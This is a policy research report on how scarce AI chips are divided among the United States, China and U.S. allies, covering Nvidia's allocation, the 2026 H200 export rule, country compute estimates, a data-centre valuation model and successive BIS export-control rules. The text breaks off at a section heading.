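Outsiders cannot see Nvidia's order book, so they cannot check whether order dates decide who is served. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls Huang's explanation seemingly disingenuous but offers no evidence of another rule. Huang's close personal attention to how chips are divided among customers is slightly better evidence of one, because a strict queue would not need much attention from a chief executive.

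The claim that allied governments and universities come behind hyperscalers is also an inference, but it does not assume favouritism. If Nvidia follows its stated rule exactly, it puts buyers with early orders and finished buildings first, and hyperscalers have more of both. If Nvidia uses discretion, a small allied buyer could end up better or worse off. Epoch AI's finding that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute is consistent with Nvidia either following its rule or using discretion.

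### The January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a 2024 chip that was by then one generation old. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had refused nearly all applications to sell such chips to China as a matter of policy. It now judges each application individually if the chip is no faster than roughly the H200 or AMD's comparable MI325X and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

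Some of the conditions concern security. The chips may not go to military users, for example, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of each shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS eased its policy only for exports from the United States, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The U.S. government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

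The conditions on supply are the ones that bear on scarcity. An exporter has to certify three things:

- Sales to China will not delay any existing or new order for the exporter's advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal waiting times.
- Production for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
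- Total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

#### How many chips does the cap allow?

The cap is cumulative, so it counts every H200 shipped since the product went on sale. BIS measures it in processing power, but counting chips gives the same result when all of them are H200s. Nvidia does not publish its H200 sales, so the Institute for Progress estimated them from Epoch AI's count of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The institute assumed that roughly half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States.

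| Step | H200s |
| --- | --- |
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | 2,100,000 |
| Of these, used in the United States (75%) | 1,575,000 |
| Maximum for China (half of U.S. use) | 787,500 |

Allowing for undercounted sales, the Institute for Progress puts the ceiling on H200 sales to China at about one million chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives a figure of up to 2 million. That would require 4 million H200s in the United States, almost as many as Epoch's worldwide count of H100s and H200s combined, so the lower estimate is more plausible. Even one million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips Chinese factories could produce in 2026, the institute estimates. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January.

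China's cap is unlikely to rise much. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to newer chips. If all 23,000 had been H200s and three-quarters had gone to American users, those sales would have added only about 8,600 chips to China's allowance.

#### Orders from allies have no protection

The supply promises and the cap refer only to customers in the United States who will use the chips there. If Nvidia sells another 100,000 H200s to data centres in Ohio, China's allowance rises by 50,000, but the same sale to Japan leaves it unchanged. Delaying a Japanese order does not count against an export licence. Even an American company has no clear protection for chips it plans to install in Frankfurt, although the Institute for Progress thinks those chips might qualify if they serve users in the United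 States.

An exporter could therefore keep all its promises at the expense of allies. Suppose Nvidia has enough high-bandwidth memory for 100,000 of its newer B200 chips, and orders for 75,000 from the United States and 25,000 from allied countries. A B200 needs eight stacks of memory and an H200 needs six. Nvidia could cancel the allied orders, use their memory to make about 33,000 H200s for China, and still deliver every American order on time. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this, but the rule's wording would permit it.

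Not all American orders were being met in 2026, so it is hard for a company to certify honestly that its sales to China take nothing from American supply. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly promise this for newly made chips, because all AI chips draw on the same limited capacity. If BIS accepted that argument, it would have to refuse licences for newly made H200s. Allied buyers would then benefit too, although the rule does not mention them.

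Enforcement has probably been looser than that. BIS offered no method for deciding when a sale diverts supply, and an exporter such as Nvidia cannot see how TSMC would have used the capacity for other customers. The allowance for "normal lead times" also weakens the rule, because a year's wait may look normal after two years of shortage. Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026), so it presumably accepted the certifications.

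#### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final text that December. A month later, the BIS rule included a similar requirement as a condition for sales that Trump had just allowed.

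The bill went further than the BIS rule by including a fair-pricing provision. Chinese customers reportedly paid about $27,000 for an H200, while online prices in the United States were around $30,000 to $34,000. An American company willing to pay $27,000 but not $30,000 may never place an order. The bill's provision covered this case, but the BIS rule did not, because it applied only to delays in filling existing orders. However, some large American buyers seem to have paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000, so Chinese customers were not necessarily getting a better price.

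A law would also have been harder to undo than an executive rule, which a president can change without Congress. This difference matters less to allies, because the GAIN AI Act would have given priority to American buyers and ranked an order from Germany no higher than the BIS rule does. Another bill with provisions on chip supply, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was before Congress in March 2026.

### Does each chip sold to China mean one fewer for allies?

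The think tank CNAS argues that sales to China do push allies back, because while production is limited, every chip exported to an authoritarian country is one that companies in the United States and allied democracies cannot have. This applies to older chips too, since an H200 uses wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging that could go into a newer chip. CNAS recommends exporting chips aggressively to allies rather than keeping them all in the United States.

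In March 2026, Nvidia stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. It had made about 250,000 of the chips since the beginning of January, but Beijing had not approved their import. A person familiar with the decision said Nvidia had to turn to what it could "achieve with certainty" while its advanced products were scarce. A few weeks later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said H200 production was starting again. The episode shows that Nvidia can switch capacity between the two chips within weeks, so making H200s for China leaves fewer newer chips for other customers.

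The Institute for Progress has estimated how many chips other customers lose when H200s are sold to China. If memory is the scarcest part and its supply cannot grow, making 100,000 H200s uses the memory stacks needed for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, so other customers lose about 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains. The institute treats this as the maximum loss, which would be smaller if memory makers could increase output or if something else were scarcer.

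#### Where would the missing chips have gone?

Even at this maximum, allies would lose less than one chip for each chip made for China. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI compute. If the 75,000 missing B200s had been split in the same proportion, 56,250 would have gone to American data centres and 18,750 to all other countries. Each H200 made for China would then mean about a fifth of a B200 fewer for the rest of the world, equivalent to a little over two-fifths of an H200 in processing power. The loss to allies must be smaller still, because the rest of the world includes China and many other countries that are not allies.

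In March the pattern was more lopsided. The Vera Rubin chips that took over the H200's capacity had confirmed orders from OpenAI, Google and other American companies, and CNAS mentions no allied buyer. Some of those chips may have ended up in data centres in allied countries, and allied customers may rent others remotely, but the change brought no visible benefit to allied governments hoping to own their hardware.

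The effect also depends on how Nvidia obtains the capacity. If it uses what it has already booked, its own customers get fewer Blackwell or Rubin chips. If it persuades TSMC to give it more, other chip designers, such as Google or AMD, get less. The capacity could even come from Apple, which would reduce the supply of iPhones but not of AI chips.

#### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply customers in the United States. Like the BIS rule, the statement left out customers in allied countries. Huang has mostly defended the sales on grounds other than supply. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in the April interview. Supporters of limited sales also argue that they keep Chinese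 companies dependent on American hardware. CNAS answers that Beijing is already spending billions on its own chips and that hardware alone does not keep customers dependent for long, but this debate does not address whether allies get fewer chips.

Nvidia's stock of finished chips gives its supply claim some support. In late 2025 it reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Selling those H200s to China would have used no new wafers or memory. But Huang said in January 2026 that Nvidia had restarted its supply chain to make more H200s, and in March that it was "going to be short" of what customers wanted. The claim is difficult to believe for chips made after that restart.

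#### When the claim fails

The claim that sales to China push allies back is weakest for old stock. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that exporting finished H200s at current prices would take supply from American buyers. However, H200s already in data centres were fully occupied, and their median rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Customers evidently wanted to use H200s but not to buy new ones, perhaps because a newer chip does more work with the same electricity. An allied university with spare server space and no prospect of getting a Blackwell might have wanted an H200 at $27,000, but it is not publicly known whether any such buyer asked for one.

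Making new H200s could reduce the supply of newer chips, most immediately by using memory. The H200 and the B200 use exactly the same memory stacks, and Nvidia can decide which chip gets them. A short production run might take little manufacturing capacity from newer chips, because TSMC makes the H200 on its 4-nanometre lines rather than the crowded 3-nanometre ones, and Amkor does much of the packaging. But the two processes share 85% to 90% of their tools, and TSMC is converting older lines to 3-nanometre work. If Nvidia kept ordering H200s, TSMC would have to leave more of the old lines unconverted.

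Cutting sales to China would also not get an allied country more chips if that country could not host them. The freed chips would go to the next customer with a building and money ready, probably an American one.

#### How large were the sales?

Before the rule appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that quantity would matter most, since a few hundred thousand H200-class chips would have a very different effect from several million. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s. If all of them had been newly made, they would have displaced at most about 67,000 B200s for other customers, including about 17,000 for customers outside the United States.

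A much larger number never reached their users. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. All of them could in principle have come from Nvidia's older stock, in which case they did not reduce the supply of newer chips. If they were all newly made, they would have used enough memory for up to 450,000 B200s. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped these shipments and had no plans to resume them.

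Licensed sales also meet only part of China's demand. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). When Washington restricted remote use in November 2026, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips intended for Chinese customers went up for resale. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

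Those resales partly support CNAS, because they show that Chinese demand had been taking up chips that others could use. But they also weaken its wider claim while the excess lasts, because an allied buyer who can choose among unsold servers does not lose one when Nvidia ships another to China, even though TSMC still reports a shortage of capacity to make new chips.

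## How much computing power do allies have, and is a lack of chips what holds them back?

Countries other than the United States and China host roughly 10% to 18% of the world's AI compute, depending on how researchers count it, and U.S. allies host only part of that. The European Union has less than 5%. The chip shortage left allies with fewer chips than they wanted, but American companies faced it too, so it explains little of the gap between allies and the United States. Slow grid connections are a larger cause in Germany, Britain and South Korea. In Canada and Finland, where companies can build data centres fairly quickly, the more likely cause is that the companies with the most money and customers are American and build mostly at home.

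### Estimates of compute by country

Companies seldom publish how many AI chips they have or where, so researchers work from indirect evidence. The best-known estimate is that the United States has about 75% of the total. It comes from *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which used public reports to list clusters, or large groups of chips wired together to work on one job. In May 2025 China was second with 15%, and Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France, all former leaders in supercomputing, as marginal. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the EU below 5%. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives 5% for all the remaining countries together.

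Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no large AI cluster in public reports from Australia, Italy or South Korea. All the major sites reported in Europe seem to have less computing power combined than one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

The cluster list covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues still consider the national shares broadly representative, but a public list is more likely to include a giant cluster announced by a company than a few dozen chips in a hospital. It probably also misses Chinese clusters. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verifiable systems.

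A newer method uses customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and most therefore cross a border to reach their users. With this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that China has a larger share of the chips by number, about 18%, but that many of them are weak.

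The customs estimate gives the rest of the world nearly twice as much as the cluster list does. Small installations probably account for some of the difference, because a crate of servers for a university appears in customs records but is too small for the cluster list. The 18% also includes India, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, so treaty allies' share must be smaller.

Customs records also contain errors. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Anyone who relied on the Malaysian figures would count more than $3 billion of equipment in the wrong country.

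Researchers can also estimate computing power from chip sales. Epoch AI uses company accounts and typical prices to estimate how many chips each designer has sold, then divides them among the largest owners. It groups the rest as "Other" without a full breakdown, and most allied buyers would fall into that category. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also notes that delivered chips can take extra time to install, so sales figures include chips that are not yet running.

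Satellite images help show which data centres exist and when each part of them was ready. Epoch's list of the largest sites had more than 60 entries in July 2026, some still under construction. Together they represented about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). The United States dominated the list, and China had three sites. This method suits very large buildings, so it reveals little about countries that have only small ones.

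| Method | United States | China | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Customs records, by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Chip sales, by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% | about 24%, including other American owners |

The American lead is growing. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, leaving 22% for the rest of the world, including China. Even so, allies may be getting more compute each year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a country whose share fell by a fifth in a year would still receive about twice as much new compute as the year before.

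Plans for the next few years would not change the order much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade, and that Europe will have less. It lists almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects in six of those countries. Of the six, Canada and South Korea have the closest defence ties to the United States and account for 7.6 gigawatts, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia account for 8.5. Developers have announced these projects but may not finish them.

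### Who controls the chips in a country

A data centre in one country can belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find a similar split across the AI supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Companies based in Switzerland have nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam's own companies have one position, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov conclude that hosting a company's headquarters or its factory is not enough to give a government control.

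Many allies are in Vietnam's position with AI compute. Five American companies own 71% of the world's total, almost the same share as the United States hosts, and that figure leaves out smaller American owners. American companies therefore probably own more compute than their country hosts, and some of the excess must be in allied countries. The size of the excess is uncertain because the two figures come from different methods. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than all countries outside the United States and China host combined.

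The users of AI chips are a different group again. Epoch AI estimates that the top AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Users may also be far from the chips. A data centre in Norway may serve people in Ohio, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the fraction of a second added by distance rarely matters for today's AI services, so a country with few chips on its soil can still use a lot of AI.

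A government can tax a local data centre, inspect it and require it to keep certain data in the country. Hosting may also help in a crisis, because a foreign provider might cut off remote customers first. But the host government does not automatically control the models that run there, and a local copy of a model soon falls behind if the developer stops updating it.

### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to explain where companies put AI data centres. It estimates what the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. It does not cover Japan. A 100-megawatt site is large, but too small to train the most advanced models.

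The imaginary owner is a hyperscaler that pays in cash and fills the building with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The costs include equipment, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes. The owner rents out each GB200 for $10 an hour at first, keeps the chips busy 70% of the time, lowers the price as newer chips appear, and replaces the chips every four years. The estimate adds up twelve years of cash flows and a final value for the business, discounting future money by about 6% a year. For the United States, the result is about $10 billion.

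The published result for each country is the average of two calculations. In one, the owner runs gas turbines on site until the grid connection is ready, and in the other, the building does not operate until then.

#### The cost of a delay

A one-year delay costs the American data centre $543 million, which the authors round to $550 million, or about 5.5% of its value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this with other setbacks:

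| Change | Loss of value |
| --- | --- |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of Finland's cool one | $60 million |

Electricity costs less than 5% of the data centre's yearly revenue in the model, so it matters less than many people expect. Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up around 80% of the construction cost. Because this equipment costs about the same everywhere, cheap land or labour saves little.

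The loss from a delay follows almost directly from the discount rate, because the owner still earns the money, only later. At a 6% discount rate, a $10 billion asset that arrives a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06 today, or about $9.43 billion. That $570 million loss is close to the model's result. A company that pays 10% for its capital would lose about 9%, so delays probably hurt small cloud companies more than the hyperscaler in the model. The estimate leaves out any lead over competitors that an AI developer gains by training a model sooner.

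#### How long it takes to build

The authors measure time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips.

| Country | Time to power |
| --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

The figures count time from when the developer has the main permits and a plan for getting power. They leave out the site search, early planning, and the year or so it takes to reach full capacity. An average German data centre would therefore need about four and a half years from approval until all its chips are running.

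The grid causes most of the delay. In Scotland a grid connection takes roughly three years, and elsewhere in Britain it can take five or more. Germany's grid is one of the most congested in Europe, and some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead. More than half of South Korea's recent power upgrades have been late, including a transmission line to the Seoul region that is eight years behind schedule. In the UAE, by contrast, officials can tell the state-owned power companies to serve AI data centres first.

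American developers also face long waits for grid power, but many avoid them by generating power on site. Among 20 large American projects, those with their own generators took an average of 13 months to start, compared with 25 for those that relied on the grid. The study raises these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues are getting longer and the sample may favour fast projects. On-site power costs more, and one large maker of gas turbines has sold out through 2028.

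The estimates for other countries rest on less evidence. For India's grid, the authors relied mainly on two projects by one company, and they have only moderate-to-low confidence in their figures outside the United States. The two-month gap between the UAE and the United States could easily be an error, but the 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is harder to dismiss as one.

The UAE ranks first overall, with a value 3.5% above that of the United States, which is second. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth.

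#### The war with Iran

The UAE's first place does not take account of the 2026 war with Iran. In March, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The war also disrupted the ports that bring in building materials. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two cases:

| | Short war | Long war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
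| Yearly war insurance, as a share of the total investment | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth place, and even that ranking may rest on too low an insurance cost. The paper cites a wartime price of $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5%, which is five times the rate it assumes for a long war. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner could insure only part of a site. Still, a company that wanted full cover at that price would find the UAE much less attractive.

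### The model does not limit the supply of chips

The model assumes that every country can get as many GB200s as it needs, at a similar price, as soon as the building is ready, without a queue or an export licence. It also assumes that every owner has as much cash as a hyperscaler and that a chip earns the same income in every country. These assumptions make sense for comparing sites, but they rule out most other reasons an ally might have little compute. The model shows that time matters more than electricity prices or taxes, but it cannot show whether time matters more than the supply of chips.

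A chip shortage can reduce the value of building a site quickly. Suppose a company orders chips today and Nvidia can deliver them in 30 months. A site ready in 24 months would stand empty for six months and start earning no sooner than a site ready in 30. The average British, South Korean or German site would still be late, but by less than the model implies. However, a buyer can also lose its place in Nvidia's queue because of a slow grid connection.

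Scarcity also makes small differences between countries more important. Going by the American figures, an 18-month delay cuts a data centre's value by about 9%, so a German site would still be worth roughly $9 billion. A hyperscaler with unlimited chips would have good reason to build in both Texas and Germany, but if it had only enough chips for one site, it would choose Texas. The chip shortage may therefore hurt countries with long delays most, even if Nvidia treats every country alike.

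If chip supply is the main constraint, faster permits in Germany would mostly change where the chips go. Germany would gain a data centre and another country would lose one, at least until chip production caught up. That would still serve the paper's purpose, which is to have democracies host more of the world's compute, not to speed up building overall.

The assumption about income is just as important. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the data centre's value, so a revenue shortfall of just over 3% would do as much damage as a year's delay. In the authors' check, cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips were within 10% of each other in most of the countries. But a 10% difference in revenue would still be worth several times the UAE's advantage over the United States. Prices in South Korea were 23% higher, which could more than make up for its slow grid if the difference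 lasted.

### Is it chips, power or money?

The chip shortage affected every country and was still going on in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If every buyer had received three times as many chips, the EU would have had much more compute, but its share would still have been under 5%.

The timing also suggests that the shortage was not the main cause of the gap. The United States already had about three-quarters of the compute on the cluster list in May 2025, when electricity was usually a tighter limit than chips. The packaging shortage of 2023 may have helped the hyperscalers get ahead. The American share rose to 78% of new compute in 2026, when chips were scarce again. This could be because shortages favour the biggest buyers, but it could equally be because American companies spent more.

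American companies spent more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, or about two-thirds of the almost $1 trillion they expected worldwide. That is close to the American share of compute. Europe also has plenty of capital. Its listed companies are worth about $18 trillion, and Norway's state fund is twice as large as Saudi Arabia's. But no European company buys AI chips on the scale of Microsoft or Google.

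The table roughly weights the causes, excluding the production shortage that all these countries share. The UAE is the only one that is not a treaty ally.

| Country | Power and buildings | U.S. export licences | Customers and capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Large | Small | Medium |
| United Kingdom | Large | Small | Medium |
| South Korea | Large | Small | Small to medium |
| Canada and Finland | Small to medium | Small | Large |
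| United Arab Emirates | Small before the war | Large | Small |

Germany is the clearest case of an ally limited by its capacity to host chips, because developers who want to build data centres there are going to a neighbouring country with a less crowded grid. More chips would help developers who have a finished building, but most new projects would still have to wait for electricity.

Britain's case fits the Carnegie model less well. OpenAI blamed energy costs when it paused its British Stargate project, but in the model, the price of power matters less than how quickly a project can get it. Even so, doubling the price costs about four-fifths as much as a year's delay, so a country with slow grid connections and expensive electricity has two serious problems.

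South Korea's higher cloud prices suggest that local demand for computing power exceeds local supply, though they could also reflect higher costs. Nvidia has promised the country chips, so electricity is more likely than chip supply to be the obstacle.

Canada and Finland are the best evidence that the grid alone does not explain why allies have so little compute. Both come close to the United States in the model, with cheap power and cool weather, and Finland approves several permits at the same time. If building time were the only factor, both should have attracted a great deal of compute. Yet Finland shares the EU's 5% with 26 other countries, and Canada is one of many countries in the 5% that remains. The model cannot explain this because it assumes that a data centre earns the same everywhere and that a hyperscaler is ready to pay for it. Both countries probably lack a large buyer that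 wants to build there. Finland also has some trouble moving electricity to where developers need it, so power may still be part of the reason.

The UAE had money, electricity and the shortest building time, so the need for an American licence was its main obstacle until the war. For Japan and Australia, the evidence is too limited to judge confidently. Neither had a large share of the known clusters in 2025, but the Carnegie model leaves out Japan, and Australia's biggest projects are still plans.

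## Which allies have U.S. export rules let buy chips, and on what terms?

Nearly all U.S. treaty allies could buy AI chips without a licence from 2023 to 2026. The exceptions were Thailand and Brazil, for which Washington began to require licences in November 2026. It did the same for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, which have no defence treaty with the United States. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt. Two earlier plans would have restricted sales to many more allies, but Washington dropped both without enforcing them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped sales to more than half of NATO's members, and a draft of March 2026 would have required permits worldwide.

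### How American rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

American export rules apply even to a chip that travels from a factory in Taiwan to a server maker in Malaysia and on to a data centre in Bangkok without entering the United States. The "foreign direct product rule" extends them to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, and practically every advanced chip factory uses some. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so a Thai company may need American permission to sell its servers to another company in Thailand.

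The U.S. government restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam, partly because it feared that chips would pass through them to Chinese buyers. NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore could still buy the chips without a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025

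A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that reversed this approach. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions for countries and companies that the U.S. government trusted. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap for companies with headquarters in the group |
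| Second | Most other countries, including Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national cap, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and others under a U.S. arms embargo | Refusal in almost all cases |

According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting large clusters of chips go to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. It also controlled exports of the weights of some of the most advanced AI models.

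#### How BIS calculated the cap

BIS set the cap in processing power. It rates each chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the second group could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027:

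790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Newer chips would have used up the basic three-year national allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap covered only about 22,000 of them. At roughly 1,000 watts each, these would draw 22 megawatts before cooling and networking, well below the 100 megawatts of the data centre in the Carnegie model.

There were several ways around the cap. A buyer could get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year, enough for most universities, without using any of its country's allowance. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. A company that passed an American security review could become a "validated end user" and buy up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. American cloud companies with a similar status could place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country in the second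 group. Microsoft could therefore have built a larger data centre near Warsaw than a Polish company could have without passing its own security review.

#### A line through NATO and the EU

The favoured group included only 10 of the EU's 27 members and 12 of the United States' 31 NATO allies. Treaty status did not explain who was included. Ireland and Taiwan were in the favoured group without a defence treaty, while Thailand, the Philippines and Poland were in the second group despite having one. Poland was spending a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member.

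Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Switzerland were among the countries that objected to the rule. The European Commission argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. The rule also conflicted with the free movement of goods among EU members, because a large shipment of chips from Berlin to Warsaw would have needed American permission.

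Washington had a reasonable case for treating some allies differently. A loyal ally can have weak customs checks or poorly guarded data centres, and a chip diverted to China is as useful there whether it came from Europe or Malaysia. A cap also gave governments a reason to negotiate security standards. But treating Portugal more strictly than Spain, for example, required evidence that Portugal was a greater risk, and different rules within a customs union would have been difficult to enforce.

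#### Would the cap have held anyone back?

The caps probably would not have limited most of the affected European countries at first. Latvia, for example, was far from needing the 50,000 H100s it was allowed. Seventeen EU members were in the second group, and their caps added up to 850,000 H100s. The entire EU, including the countries without caps, had less than 5% of the world's AI compute, or less than about 750,000 of the 15 million H100 equivalents sold by early 2026.

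The cap mattered more for a single very large project. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One in Poland using B200s would have exceeded the national cap several times over, unless its operator became a validated end user. A developer choosing between Spain and Portugal that spring also had a reason to prefer Spain, even if its first building fit under the Portuguese cap.

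Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the later November rule, attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and from American allies and partners. Since BIS never enforced the caps, they cannot explain why Poland or Portugal had few chips in 2025. Their effects were political, though they may also have changed some investment plans in the four months before the announcement. Nobody seems to have measured those changes.

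The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half. Some of its provisions restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which of those provisions still applied.

### The draft of March 2026

The draft replacement that surfaced in March 2026 was stricter than the Diffusion Rule in one respect. It would have required permits for chips going anywhere outside the United States, including to the closest allies, whereas the Diffusion Rule had let companies from the first group buy without a cap.

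The draft sorted orders by size, with thresholds at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The smallest orders would have received the lightest review, and larger orders would have faced stricter conditions. At 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to take part, and the terms could have included investment in the United States.

These thresholds would have affected allied buyers very differently. A university that wanted 500 chips would have had to file a form and perhaps wait a short time. A European gigafactory of 100,000 chips would have been at the middle threshold. Only a few projects outside the United States and China were large enough to reach the top one, since 200,000 chips of the B200's generation need at least 200 megawatts for the chips alone.

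Critics objected that the administration was bringing back the worldwide licensing it had scrapped ten months earlier. Nvidia fills orders partly according to when a data centre will be ready, so a German buyer waiting for a permit could have fallen behind an American company that needed none. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days. The draft, like the Diffusion Rule, never stopped a shipment, but allied governments had learned for the second time in 14 months that their access to chips might depend on a permit.

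### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the next rule in mid-November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, following an executive order.

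The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and keeps the older licence requirements for countries such as the UAE. It also adds a licence requirement for five countries and a separate control on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Under the Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
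| --- | --- | --- |
| A German or Japanese company at home | No cap | No licence for ordinary use |
| A Polish, Portuguese or Swiss company at home | National cap, with exceptions | No licence for ordinary use |
| A Singaporean or Thai company at home | National cap, with exceptions | Licence |
| An American company's data centre in Singapore or Thailand | Allowed within limits after a security review | No licence for ordinary use, but the exporter must report |
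| A company in the UAE | National cap, with exceptions | Licence |

#### Licences for five countries

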